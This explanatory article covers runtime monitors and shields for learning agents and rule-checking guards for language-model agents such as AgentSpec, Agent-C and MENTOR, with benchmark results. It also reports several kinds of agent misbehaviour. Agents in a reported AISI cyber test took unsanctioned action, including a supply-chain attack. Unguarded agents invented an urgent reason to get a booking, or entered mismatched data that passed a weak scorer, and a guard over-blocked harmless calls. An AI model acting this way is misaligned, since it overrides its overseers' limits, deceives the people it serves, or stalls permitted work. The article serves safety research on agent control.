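A delivery drone that never takes off obeys every safety rule, such as a height limit, but delivers nothing. Its owner might therefore add the rule "every parcel eventually arrives". This is a liveness property, so a shield can't enforce it the way it enforces a height limit. Learning by trial and error can't guarantee it either without some prior knowledge of the environment.

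### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness in 1985, worked out what a monitor can achieve by stopping a program in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and many operating system security checks work this way.

Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the run so far. Suppose that run doesn't yet satisfy the rule but some continuation would, as when a parcel is still in the depot. If the monitor doesn't intervene, the program may end there and leave the rule broken. If the monitor stops the program, the rule is also broken, and the monitor has prevented a run that might have satisfied it. A monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps and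 can't be corrected later.

Schneider's example is a shop that takes payment for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else between taking the money and providing the service, but not from taking the money and then doing nothing.

Blocking also cannot enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than thirty minutes" is a safety property, but if the drone is stopped after 29 minutes, the customer keeps waiting. Schneider points out that the same limit becomes enforceable if it is measured in the program's own steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

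Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can insert its own actions and hold back those the program attempts. One of their rules requires any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back each action, letting the program continue as if the action had happened, and releases all the actions together once the program performs the audit. If the audit never comes, the actions never take effect, and a run in which nothing happens satisfies the rule. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

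This enforces a liveness property, but only by making the program's actions depend on the audit. The monitor could instead insert an audit at the start of every run, but that would change the runs of programs that were going to perform one anyway. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to leave valid runs unchanged.

Holding actions back works for rules that a valid run satisfies again and again. It doesn't work for "every order eventually arrives". If a new order always comes in before the drone has delivered the previous one, the orders are never all complete at the same time. The monitor would then hold everything back for ever, even though a drone left alone would have served every customer. Ligatti and colleagues make this point with a program that must eventually close every file or other resource it opens.

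The monitor also has to be able to fake the actions it holds back. It can't hold back an email until it sees the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. It also can't fake a drone's flight, because the drone has to react to wind that it meets only by flying.

### Why a shield cannot tell when to step in

A shield can replace actions as well as block them. Suppose it took control and delivered the parcel whenever the drone had waited too long. If it took over after thirty minutes, it would be enforcing a thirty-minute deadline, and it would interfere with a drone that was about to deliver in the thirty-first minute. Any other time limit has the same flaw. If the shield instead waited for proof that the drone would never deliver, it would never take over.

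The water tank's shield could wait until the last safe moment to intervene. A rule that something must "eventually" happen has no such moment, because waiting one more minute never breaks it.

A shield can, however, keep the goal within reach, for example by stopping the drone from using so much battery on a detour that it could no longer get to the customer. This doesn't guarantee the delivery, because a drone with a charger in its depot can stay there forever without putting the customer out of reach. Likewise, the supervisor for the cat and the mouse keeps a way back open for both animals but can't make them return.

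The agent therefore has to make progress on its own, and it usually does so because it has learned that delivering parcels earns a reward. This raises the question of how much practice would guarantee that it has learned to reach its goal.

### What finitely many trials can show

Learning theory has a standard form for such a guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer chooses an accuracy ε and an error probability δ. After a certain number of trials, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown in advance.

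Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a rule in temporal logic is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the rule has been kept. "The parcel arrives within 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "the parcel eventually arrives" is not, because however many steps have passed, a drone that has not delivered the parcel could still deliver it later.

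The counterexample needs only three states and two actions. For the drone, it could be a closed hangar with two buttons. One button opens the door and the other locks it permanently, but the drone doesn't know which is which. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The rule is that the drone must eventually leave. It is certain to get out if it keeps pressing the right button, and certain to be locked in if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

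The drone may practise for N presses, starting again whenever the door opens or locks. The probability that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − p)^N. In that case the drone has no evidence about the buttons and can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible hangars its guess will be wrong at least half the time. The error probability is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N, and keeping it down to δ requires

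N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For an error probability of 5 per cent, this gives:

| Probability that a press works | Fewest practice presses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2,300,000 |

No number of presses the designer chooses is enough for every hangar. A smaller p makes the evidence harder to find, but the choice of button matters just as much, because even a one-in-a-million event is certain to happen over unlimited time.

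A deadline removes the problem. If the drone has to leave within 100 presses and each press of the right button opens the door with a probability of one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong button lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.0001. In general, events too rare to appear in practice have little effect on the chance of success before the deadline. The guarantee is only that the drone does nearly as well as the best policy, which almost always fails in this hangar.

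Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on their counterexample, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply as p fell.

### "Always" has the same problem

Safety properties are the ones a shield can enforce, but they are no easier to learn. In the hangar, the rule "never lock the door" leads to the same choice between two buttons, with the same lack of evidence. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee for safety properties in general.

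They also show how sensitive the answer becomes when time is unlimited. In one of their examples, a policy is certain to stay safe forever. An arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes a different policy the best one, and that policy is certain to fail in the original environment. An extremely accurate estimate of the probabilities can therefore still lead to the worst possible choice.

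A shield meant to keep an agent safe indefinitely faces the same obstacle. Even with better statistics, part of its guarantee therefore has to come from prior knowledge, such as the range of flows in the water tank or the lower bound on the car's braking.

### Ways round the theorem

Adding a deadline is the simplest way to avoid this problem, but some goals don't naturally have one. A security robot, for instance, should keep returning to each room for as long as it operates. Other methods change the goal slightly, use extra knowledge or provide a weaker guarantee.

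**Discounting** gives a drone that arrives at step k a reward of γᵏ instead of 1. Events in the distant future then hardly count, so efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. But discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose one route takes 2 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while another takes 30 steps and always succeeds. The rule "eventually arrive" favours the second route. The discounted scores are:

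| Discount factor | Short route, 90 per cent success | Long route, certain success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99² = 0.88 | 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999² = 0.90 | 0.999³⁰ = 0.97 |

With γ at 0.99, the drone learns to take the risky route. Alur and colleagues describe methods that recover the best policy for the original rule if γ is close enough to 1. How close γ has to be depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

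A known minimum probability limits how rare an event can be. If the designers know that each button has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each press, about 3,000 presses give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a related quantity called the recurrence time, T. Every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and T is long enough for the run to have visited every state in such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. After T steps, the agent's behaviour so far is a good guide to what it will do forever.

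Given T, the algorithm learns a near-optimal policy for any rule written in temporal logic. To encourage exploration, it treats each action as leading to success until it has tried that action often enough to estimate its effects. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with T and the other inputs.

If the designers don't know T, they can calculate an upper limit from the minimum transition probability p_min and the number of states n:

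T ≤ 2n × log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minⁿ)

For a minimum probability of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives about 22,000 steps with three states and about 740 billion with ten. It covers the worst case, in which the agent has to pass through every state by a chain of unlikely transitions. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but a designer who knows only p_min can't count on that.

**Giving up the finishing date** allows learning without any such knowledge. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, describe an algorithm for "eventually reach" goals that works in stages. In stage k it assumes that the minimum transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, and it learns a policy with an accuracy and an error probability of 1/2ᵏ as well. The proof has three steps:

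1. After enough stages, the assumed minimum is at or below the true one, so the PAC guarantee applies from then on. For a button that works once in a million presses, this happens at stage 20.
2. Later still, the accuracy becomes finer than the gap between the best policies and the next best. A policy that is nearly optimal must then be exactly optimal.
3. The error probabilities add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong.

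From some stage onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. Earlier work had shown only that the policies' chances of success approach the best possible value. Other temporal-logic rules can be translated into "eventually reach" goals, so the result matters for them too. In tests on standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly.

However, the stage at which this happens depends on the minimum probability and the gap between policies, both unknown. The algorithm eventually finds the best policy, but nobody can tell from its output whether it has done so yet. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to an operator who has to decide today whether to release the drone.

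### A shield that keeps goals within reach

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with goals that have no deadline. It also addresses a weakness of earlier shields, whose guarantees lapse when the environment does something the designers had ruled out.

The specifications use GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a restricted part of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the system will keep to these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can each include starting conditions, rules about what may follow what, and goals that must come true again and again. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a system could keep such guarantees, whereas for temporal logic in general the time can grow doubly exponentially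 with the length of the formula.

One of their two test problems is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. It mustn't run when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. In simplified form, the specification is:

```
assume:     always (if the pump has run for two steps,
                    the water is not high next)
            always (high water and methane never occur together)

guarantee:  always (if the water is high, the pump is on next)
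            always (if there is methane, the pump is off next)
```

The shield allows only actions that keep the system in its winning region, from which it can still meet all its guarantees, including the recurring goals. Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield keeps these goals achievable but doesn't enforce them. An agent could keep choosing permitted actions forever without reaching any of them.

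Making a recurring goal achievable can also require new assumptions. When the researchers added the goal that high water must always eventually clear, the computer reported that no system could guarantee it, because methane might stay in the mine forever and keep the pump off. They had to assume that another two-step period without methane would always come. That assumption is itself a liveness property, so no finite record can show that the mine has broken it. A monitor can only warn that no such period has occurred for a long time.

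### Repairing a broken specification

If high water and methane do occur together, the original specification requires the pump to be both on and off. A program that checks the assumptions at every step detects this, and the system then pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A learner weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. For the mine, it can simply drop the assumption that high water and methane never occur together.
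2. A second program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can, the program computes a new shield.
3. If not, the program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learner uses this to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat the process until the system can keep the guarantees that remain.

In the mine, the repaired rule is that the pump must run if the water is high *and there is no methane*. Weakening the methane rule would also have removed the conflict, so logic alone doesn't determine which rule to change. The researchers weakened the pumping rule because they assumed that running the pump in methane is the greater danger.

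Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification's assumptions are consistent with the event that broke the old ones and allow everything the old ones allowed. They also prove that the system can keep its guarantees and that any run that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones, so the repair may remove demands on the system but adds none. The system can also continue from its current state without running out of permitted actions.

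The theorem doesn't limit how much the repair may weaken the guarantees. The search tries smaller changes first, but in the worst case it could end with a guarantee that is always true and so rules out no behaviour. The repair also starts only after the environment has broken an assumption, which is too late if the first violation causes the harm. Pausing a mine pump is also easier than pausing a drone in flight. The researchers acknowledge that repairs can become slow when specifications are large or need frequent changes.

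Their second test was *Seaquest*, a submarine game, where the shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step. In testing, it fell by two per step once the level reached 48. The table shows the results after the assumptions failed, averaged over ten training runs for the mine and five for *Seaquest*. "Safe" is the share of runs in which the agent followed the repaired pumping and methane rules or, in *Seaquest*, never ran out of oxygen.

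| Agent | Mine: safe | Mine: reward | *Seaquest*: safe | *Seaquest*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | −672 | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed shield from the original specification | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Shield with repair | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |
| CPO, which limits average violations | 1% | −780 | 100% | 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, which does the same | 1% | −691 | 100% | 22 |

Of these, only the repaired shield stayed safe in both tests, and in the mine it earned only slightly less reward than the fixed shield. Handing control to a controller computed from the repaired rules, with no learning, would also have kept the mine safe, but with a much lower reward of −1,018. In *Seaquest*, the agent with the repaired shield scored 59, down from 225 in training. Georgescu and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder conditions and to limits on how well the agent's training carried over.

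These results concern safety only. The *Seaquest* specification also required the submarine to keep rescuing divers at several depths. The published record of one repair shows that the system removed two of these rescue goals because it could no longer guarantee that the submarine would reach those depths and return before its oxygen ran out. The 100 per cent score doesn't reflect the lost goals or measure whether the agent pursued the remaining ones. The record at least lists the dropped goals, so an operator can decide whether the mission is still worth continuing.

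### Deadlines that hold during learning

If a goal has a deadline, a filter can calculate when to intervene. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this to make an agent complete timed tasks while it is still learning something else. In one simulation, the agent is rewarded for monitoring a region but must also visit one of two moving chargers at least once every 90 time steps.

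The filter calculates how much time the agent can spare. For a single target, the formula is

spare time = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left) / (agent's top speed − strongest disturbance)

The fraction is the longest the journey could take if the target moved directly away and the disturbance always pushed the agent back. Suppose a drone can fly at 10 metres per second in still air, the wind blows at up to 2 metres per second, the charger moves at up to 1 metre per second, and the drone has 90 seconds left. At a distance of 400 metres, the journey takes at most (400 + 90) / 8 ≈ 61 seconds, so the drone has about 29 seconds to spare. At 630 metres, it has no time to spare and must leave at once.

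As the spare time runs out, the filter corrects the agent's chosen movement just enough for the agent to reach the target on time. With several tasks, the filter first finds an order in which the agent can complete them all, then follows whichever deadline is tightest. The agent needs to know where the targets are now but not where they will go.

The agent met the charging rule in 99.56 per cent of cases during training. In a harder test, it had to reach two randomly moving targets in set periods, stay with each for ten steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It met all these requirements in 95.2 per cent of cases. In both tests, it earned less reward than an agent without timed tasks because it had to keep leaving the region it was monitoring.

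The method assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, without having to turn or accelerate. It also assumes known limits on the disturbance and on the targets' speeds, and a starting position from which the agent can complete every task. Yüksel and colleagues tested it only in simulation and leave more complex vehicles to future work.

Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the agent can't move fast enough to satisfy the filter's condition, the filter relaxes the condition. The resulting delay has a proven limit, but that limit depends on how far the filter has to relax the condition, so the operator doesn't have a fixed maximum in advance. A drone that reaches its charger two steps late is unharmed if the designers left a margin in the battery, but it crashes if they set the deadline at the moment the battery runs out.

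## Language-model agents held to formal rules and plans

The agents described so far choose from a short list of actions, such as opening a valve or moving one cell north. A language-model agent acts by writing calls to tools, which are programs that search a database, run code or send a payment. The model writes a call, such as `transfer(recipient="Bob", amount=100)`, the tool returns a result, and the model writes the next call.

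Shielding a language-model agent is harder because nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. The recipient can be any string, and a tool that runs code accepts any program. Nobody has a complete model of the environment either. The water tank's designers could state how fast the level might change, but no one can list everything a customer might ask or a website might contain. The rules also start as prose written for people, such as travel policies and insurance contracts, and someone has to formalize them.

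Designers can't rely on the model to stay within its task on its own, either. According to the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test in July 2026. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), a later AISI study, examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on.

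Researchers have tried two main designs. In one, the model chooses each action, which is checked against formal rules before it takes effect. In the other, the model only proposes a plan or translates text into logic, and a symbolic program makes the decision.

### A rule that intercepts a payment

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for checking actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One of their examples guards payments:

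```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob:

1. The model writes a call to the transfer tool. This is the rule's trigger, so AgentSpec intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. A short function tests whether Bob is a family member. If he is the user's son, the condition is false and the payment goes ahead.
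3. If Bob is a new colleague, the condition is true, and AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm.
4. If the user agrees, the agent sends the money. Otherwise it stops.

A rule can also stop the agent at once, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model to re-examine its plan. Like a shield placed after the agent, AgentSpec works without changing the model. But it checks only the run so far and the next action. It doesn't compute a winning region, so it may allow an action that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish.

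The protection is only as good as the function that tests the condition. Wang and colleagues suggest guarding against file deletion with a function that searches the agent's code for commands such as `rm`. This function doesn't analyze what the code does, so it would miss a program that deletes the same file with an unlisted command.

AgentSpec has no safety theorem, so the evidence for it comes from tests. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent but reported results with and without the rules for only one, a simulated household robot. Another, a coding agent, received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. The researchers report over 90 per cent, which matches their table if one excludes two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. They inspected the programs in those categories and found that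 they didn't contain the expected fault. They also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

Without the rules, the household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in some categories, and with them it carried out none. However, the rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, a relative drop of about 7 per cent. In a driving simulator, a car with the rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Each check took less than 3 milliseconds.

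The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. The results therefore show that the language can express useful rules, but they are weaker evidence about risks nobody has described.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many company rules concern the sequence of actions. For instance, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. Temporal logic can express such rules directly, and according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the main language for specifying agents' plans.

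Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C around rules of this kind. In simplified form, its identity rule is:

```
before  get_order_details(order)
require an earlier find_user_by_email that succeeded
        and returned the owner of this order
```

Agent-C records every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for packaged agent skills, also makes each decision with a single solver query.

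Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules so far, it still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. The theorem holds for every language model, provided that no other program changes the shop's data in the meantime and that the functions Agent-C uses to read those data are correct. A run complies as long as the agent could still satisfy every rule, so if a rule requires the agent to close each file it opens, a run complies while a file is open. If the session ends with the file still open, Agent-C can do no more than report an error.

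The table shows results for one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on simulated customer-service tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also kept to the policy. DynaGuard is a separate language model that judges each call against the policy in prose. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves.

| Guard | Retail: kept to policy | Retail: completed | Airline: kept to policy | Airline: completed |
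|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The theorem predicts full compliance if the formal rules match the written policy, so the completion figures are more informative than the compliance figures. Agent-C more than doubled the unguarded agent's completion rate in both settings, partly because the unguarded agent broke the policy in many tasks it otherwise finished. The agent guarded by AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than the one guarded by Agent-C, but it broke the policy about a fifth of the time. DynaGuard made the retail agent more compliant but cut its completed tasks by more than half. When simulated users pushed for forbidden actions, unguarded agents sometimes caused harm, while agents guarded by Agent-C caused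 none.

### A shield that suggests the next step

A blocked agent may not work out what to do instead. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore designed a shield that also recommends a permitted action. Their running example is a company's travel manual, which contains three rules: check the distance before booking, don't fly less than 500 kilometres, and book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. In simplified form, the first two rules and the task itself look like this for a trip from x to y:

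```
no booking from x to y until someone has checked the distance
always (if the distance is under 500 km,
        no flight from x to y from then on)
eventually (a booking from x to y succeeds)
```

MENTOR applies these formulas to each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. MENTOR uses Z3 to check the rule about business class, which concerns the content of a call rather than its place in the sequence.

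MENTOR enforces the temporal rules by turning them into a two-player game, similar to the water tank's, in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. Each position records only which requirements remain, so the designers don't need to model airlines or the user. At every position, a program marks tools as unsafe if using them would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It marks others as progressing if they bring an unfinished duty closer to completion.

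Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason:

| Step | The agent proposes | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a train booking | blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| 2 | a flight booking | blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | a distance check | allows it; the result is 700 km |
| 4 | a business-class flight | blocks it and suggests the same flight in economy |
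| 5 | an economy flight | allows it; the booking succeeds |

An ordinary shield can't enforce a goal without a deadline, such as the requirement that a booking eventually succeed. The agent must call `done` to end its session, and MENTOR blocks this call until the booking succeeds. The agent could still make harmless calls indefinitely. In their main tests, Anand and colleagues limited each session to 40 calls and let the agent finish after 25 even if it had booked nothing.

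MENTOR can deliver its advice as text in the tool's reply. It can also change the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) if the designers have access to them. It sets the probability of an unsafe tool's name to zero, adds a bonus to that of a tool that makes progress, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The bonus starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.5 with each step in which the agent doesn't use the tool.

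Suppose the agent has checked the distance, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to checking it again, 0.2 to booking a flight and 0.1 to finishing. If each action's name is a single token, the shield removes the option to finish and raises the value of booking to 0.7, which makes the two remaining options equally likely. If the agent checks the distance again and the model's probabilities stay the same, the value of booking rises to 1.2 and its probability to 0.63.

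### What blocking costs

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on MANTRA, their own benchmark of tasks governed by written manuals. The table gives the average share of runs in which four open-weight models completed the task and followed the manual. Progent, another guard, lets a language model rewrite its rules during a session and then applies those rules mechanically.

| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
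|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| MENTOR, advice as text | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, changed probabilities | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

DynaGuard lowered success in all four domains. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly treated every call as needing the user's confirmation. On a business-class request, AgentSpec correctly blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. Some unguarded agents responded to the airline's refusal by inventing an urgent reason for the trip. MENTOR blocks this by accepting only a reason the user gave in the original request.

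MENTOR also seems to make agents fail some tasks they would otherwise complete. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in five attempts. When MENTOR gave its advice as text, this share fell in 8 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, mostly for the stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini in Sneaky Sasquatch, it fell from 95 to 86 per cent. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but together they suggest that the shield sometimes blocks a valid solution. On the Operations tasks, the strongest open-weight model also did slightly better with AgentSpec than with MENTOR.

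A company that runs the same task every day needs consistency more than occasional success. Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts. By this stricter measure, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 21 to 40 per cent on retail tasks and from 34 to 61 per cent on airline tasks. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from other researchers, MENTOR raised Qwen3's score on banking tasks from 37 to 80 per cent.

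The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's results for unguarded agents vary. In the main comparison, unguarded Qwen3.6 completed 21 per cent of the retail tasks in all five runs. In a later comparison with the same number of tasks, it completed 39 per cent, almost the same as its 40 per cent with MENTOR.

MENTOR also depends on a second language model, the labeller, which turns the user's request and any free-text results into facts that the rules can use. Errors in this grounding step can greatly reduce task completion. In Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 completed 80 per cent of tasks in all three of its runs when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. With open-weight labellers that had no special training, it completed between 2 and 7 per cent, far fewer than without a shield. A small open-weight model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised the figure to 68 per cent.

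### A model that proposes and a program that decides

The second design takes the final decision away from the language model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposed an early version called LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, and separate programs called critics check it against the requirements. If a critic finds a fault, the model revises the plan. A critic could, for example, enforce Weld and Etzioni's constraint by rejecting any plan that deletes a file without a backup.

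*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) explains the reasoning for using separate critics. Some studies that credited language models with planning used tasks whose steps hardly affected one another. In others, a person did the checking by asking for new plans until one looked right. The claim that language models can't plan described the models of early 2024, and later models plan far better. The argument for separate critics doesn't depend on that claim, because even a good planner can make a mistake that a reliable critic would catch.

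Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, use the language model as a translator. ATA stands for Autonomous Trustworthy Agents, and their example decides whether an insurance policy covers a claim. Before any claims arrive, a model translates the 20 to 50 pages of terms into logic, and experts can correct the result. Suppose a travel policy covers a cancellation when a relative falls ill, and its definition of a relative excludes cousins. The rule would be:

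for all people x and y: if relative(x, y) and sick(y), then covered(x)

When Alice submits a claim because her sister Beth is ill, a smaller language model extracts the facts relative(Alice, Beth) and sick(Beth). Z3 then adds the assumption that Alice is not covered. That assumption contradicts the rule and the facts, so the claim is valid, and Z3 returns the rules and facts that produced the contradiction. If Beth is a cousin, the model should not extract relative(Alice, Beth). Z3 then finds a consistent situation in which Alice is not covered, so ATA rejects the claim.

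Logic guarantees that an approval follows from the rules and the facts. Peer and Stabinger also explain why Z3 always reaches an answer: each claim names only finitely many people and things. Whether the rules match the policy and the facts match the claim is a question for testing. They compared ATA with a language model that read the policy and decided the claim by itself. The figures are the percentage of correct decisions:

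| System | Travel (130 claims) | Electronics (240) | Dental (230) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.0 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 65.9 | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| ATA, without human corrections | 72.9 | 74.0 | 88.6 |

ATA did better than the reasoning model on two sets of claims and worse on the third, but the differences are small given how few claims there were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that read the policy directly, reached 76.5 per cent on the travel claims, better than the uncorrected ATA. ATA's clearest advantage at this stage was that it gave the same answers every time it processed the same claims.

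### How much translation loses

Peer and Stabinger then compared each rule in the travel policy with its translation and corrected the errors they found, without using any of the test claims:

| Correction | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| adding clauses that the translation had left out | 4.71 |
| adding missing symbols that a clause needed | 4.82 |
| clarifying ambiguous definitions | 4.70 |

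Together, these changes raised accuracy from 72.94 to 87.17 per cent. Two of the three kinds of error were omissions, which are hard to notice because the remaining rules can look sensible.

The prover applies the rules exactly, so the remaining mistakes must come from the translated rules, the extracted facts or the reference answers. When the researchers kept the corrected rules but used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to process the claims, accuracy fell to 76.19 per cent, which suggests that the extracted facts are a source of error. Omitted facts mostly hurt the policyholder, because ATA approves a claim only if it can prove that the policy covers it. If the language model overlooks a relevant illness, ATA can reject a valid claim. A claimant who manipulates the language model can't add a rule to the policy but might add a false fact.

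Wang and colleagues also tested how well OpenAI's o1 model could write AgentSpec rules from a description of each agent and its risks. For the coding agent, these rules caught 87.26 per cent of the risky programs. For the household robot, 95.56 per cent of the actions the rules blocked were dangerous, but they caught only 70.96 per cent of all dangerous actions. (The paper also gives 95.56 per cent as the share of dangerous cases caught, which contradicts the 70.96 per cent figure.) For the car, the rules prevented five of eight violations, whereas the handwritten rules had prevented all eight.

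The faulty rules tended to be too narrow or too broad. One protected only the files that had appeared in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Another rule, meant to stop the robot from spilling liquids on the wrong things, banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

MENTOR tries to catch such errors automatically. One language model translates the manual into rules, and another reads the same manual and writes example sessions labelled as permitted or forbidden. A program compares the rules with these labels, and the models revise their work until the rules and labels agree or a fixed number of rounds has passed. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

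The choice of translator matters a great deal. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64 per cent of the Operations tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5, but on only 34 per cent with rules from Claude Sonnet. In an easier case, Kamath and colleagues found that their agent performed equally well with rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with handwritten ones. That test covered one shop's policy and one agent, and measured the agent's results rather than the accuracy of each rule.

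*FormalJudge* (2026) describes translating ordinary language into formal specifications as undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it correctly in every case. It proposes breaking each requirement into smaller parts that are easier to check. People would still have to confirm that the parts match what they meant, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that most people lack the expertise to use formal languages correctly.

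### Missing rules and conflicting rules

A checker that blocks only what its rules forbid allows everything the rules don't mention. Anand and colleagues found an example in SOP-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent registers hospital patients. The agent must look up details such as a patient's insurance status, then enter them in a registration tool. The scoring program checked only the tool's output, and the simulated tool returned the correct output whatever the agent entered. In 68 per cent of the unguarded Qwen3's successful runs, the agent had entered details that didn't match its own lookups. With MENTOR, which had a rule comparing the two, no successful run had this fault.

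Rules that are each reasonable can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires the agent to email a receipt after every refund and another forbids emails that contain payment details. If every receipt contains such details, an agent that issues a refund can't satisfy both rules. AgentSpec would allow the refund and then block the receipt. A game computed from both rules together would mark the refund as unsafe from the start. This avoids the violation, but the customer gets no money back and the company may not realise that its own rules are the cause.

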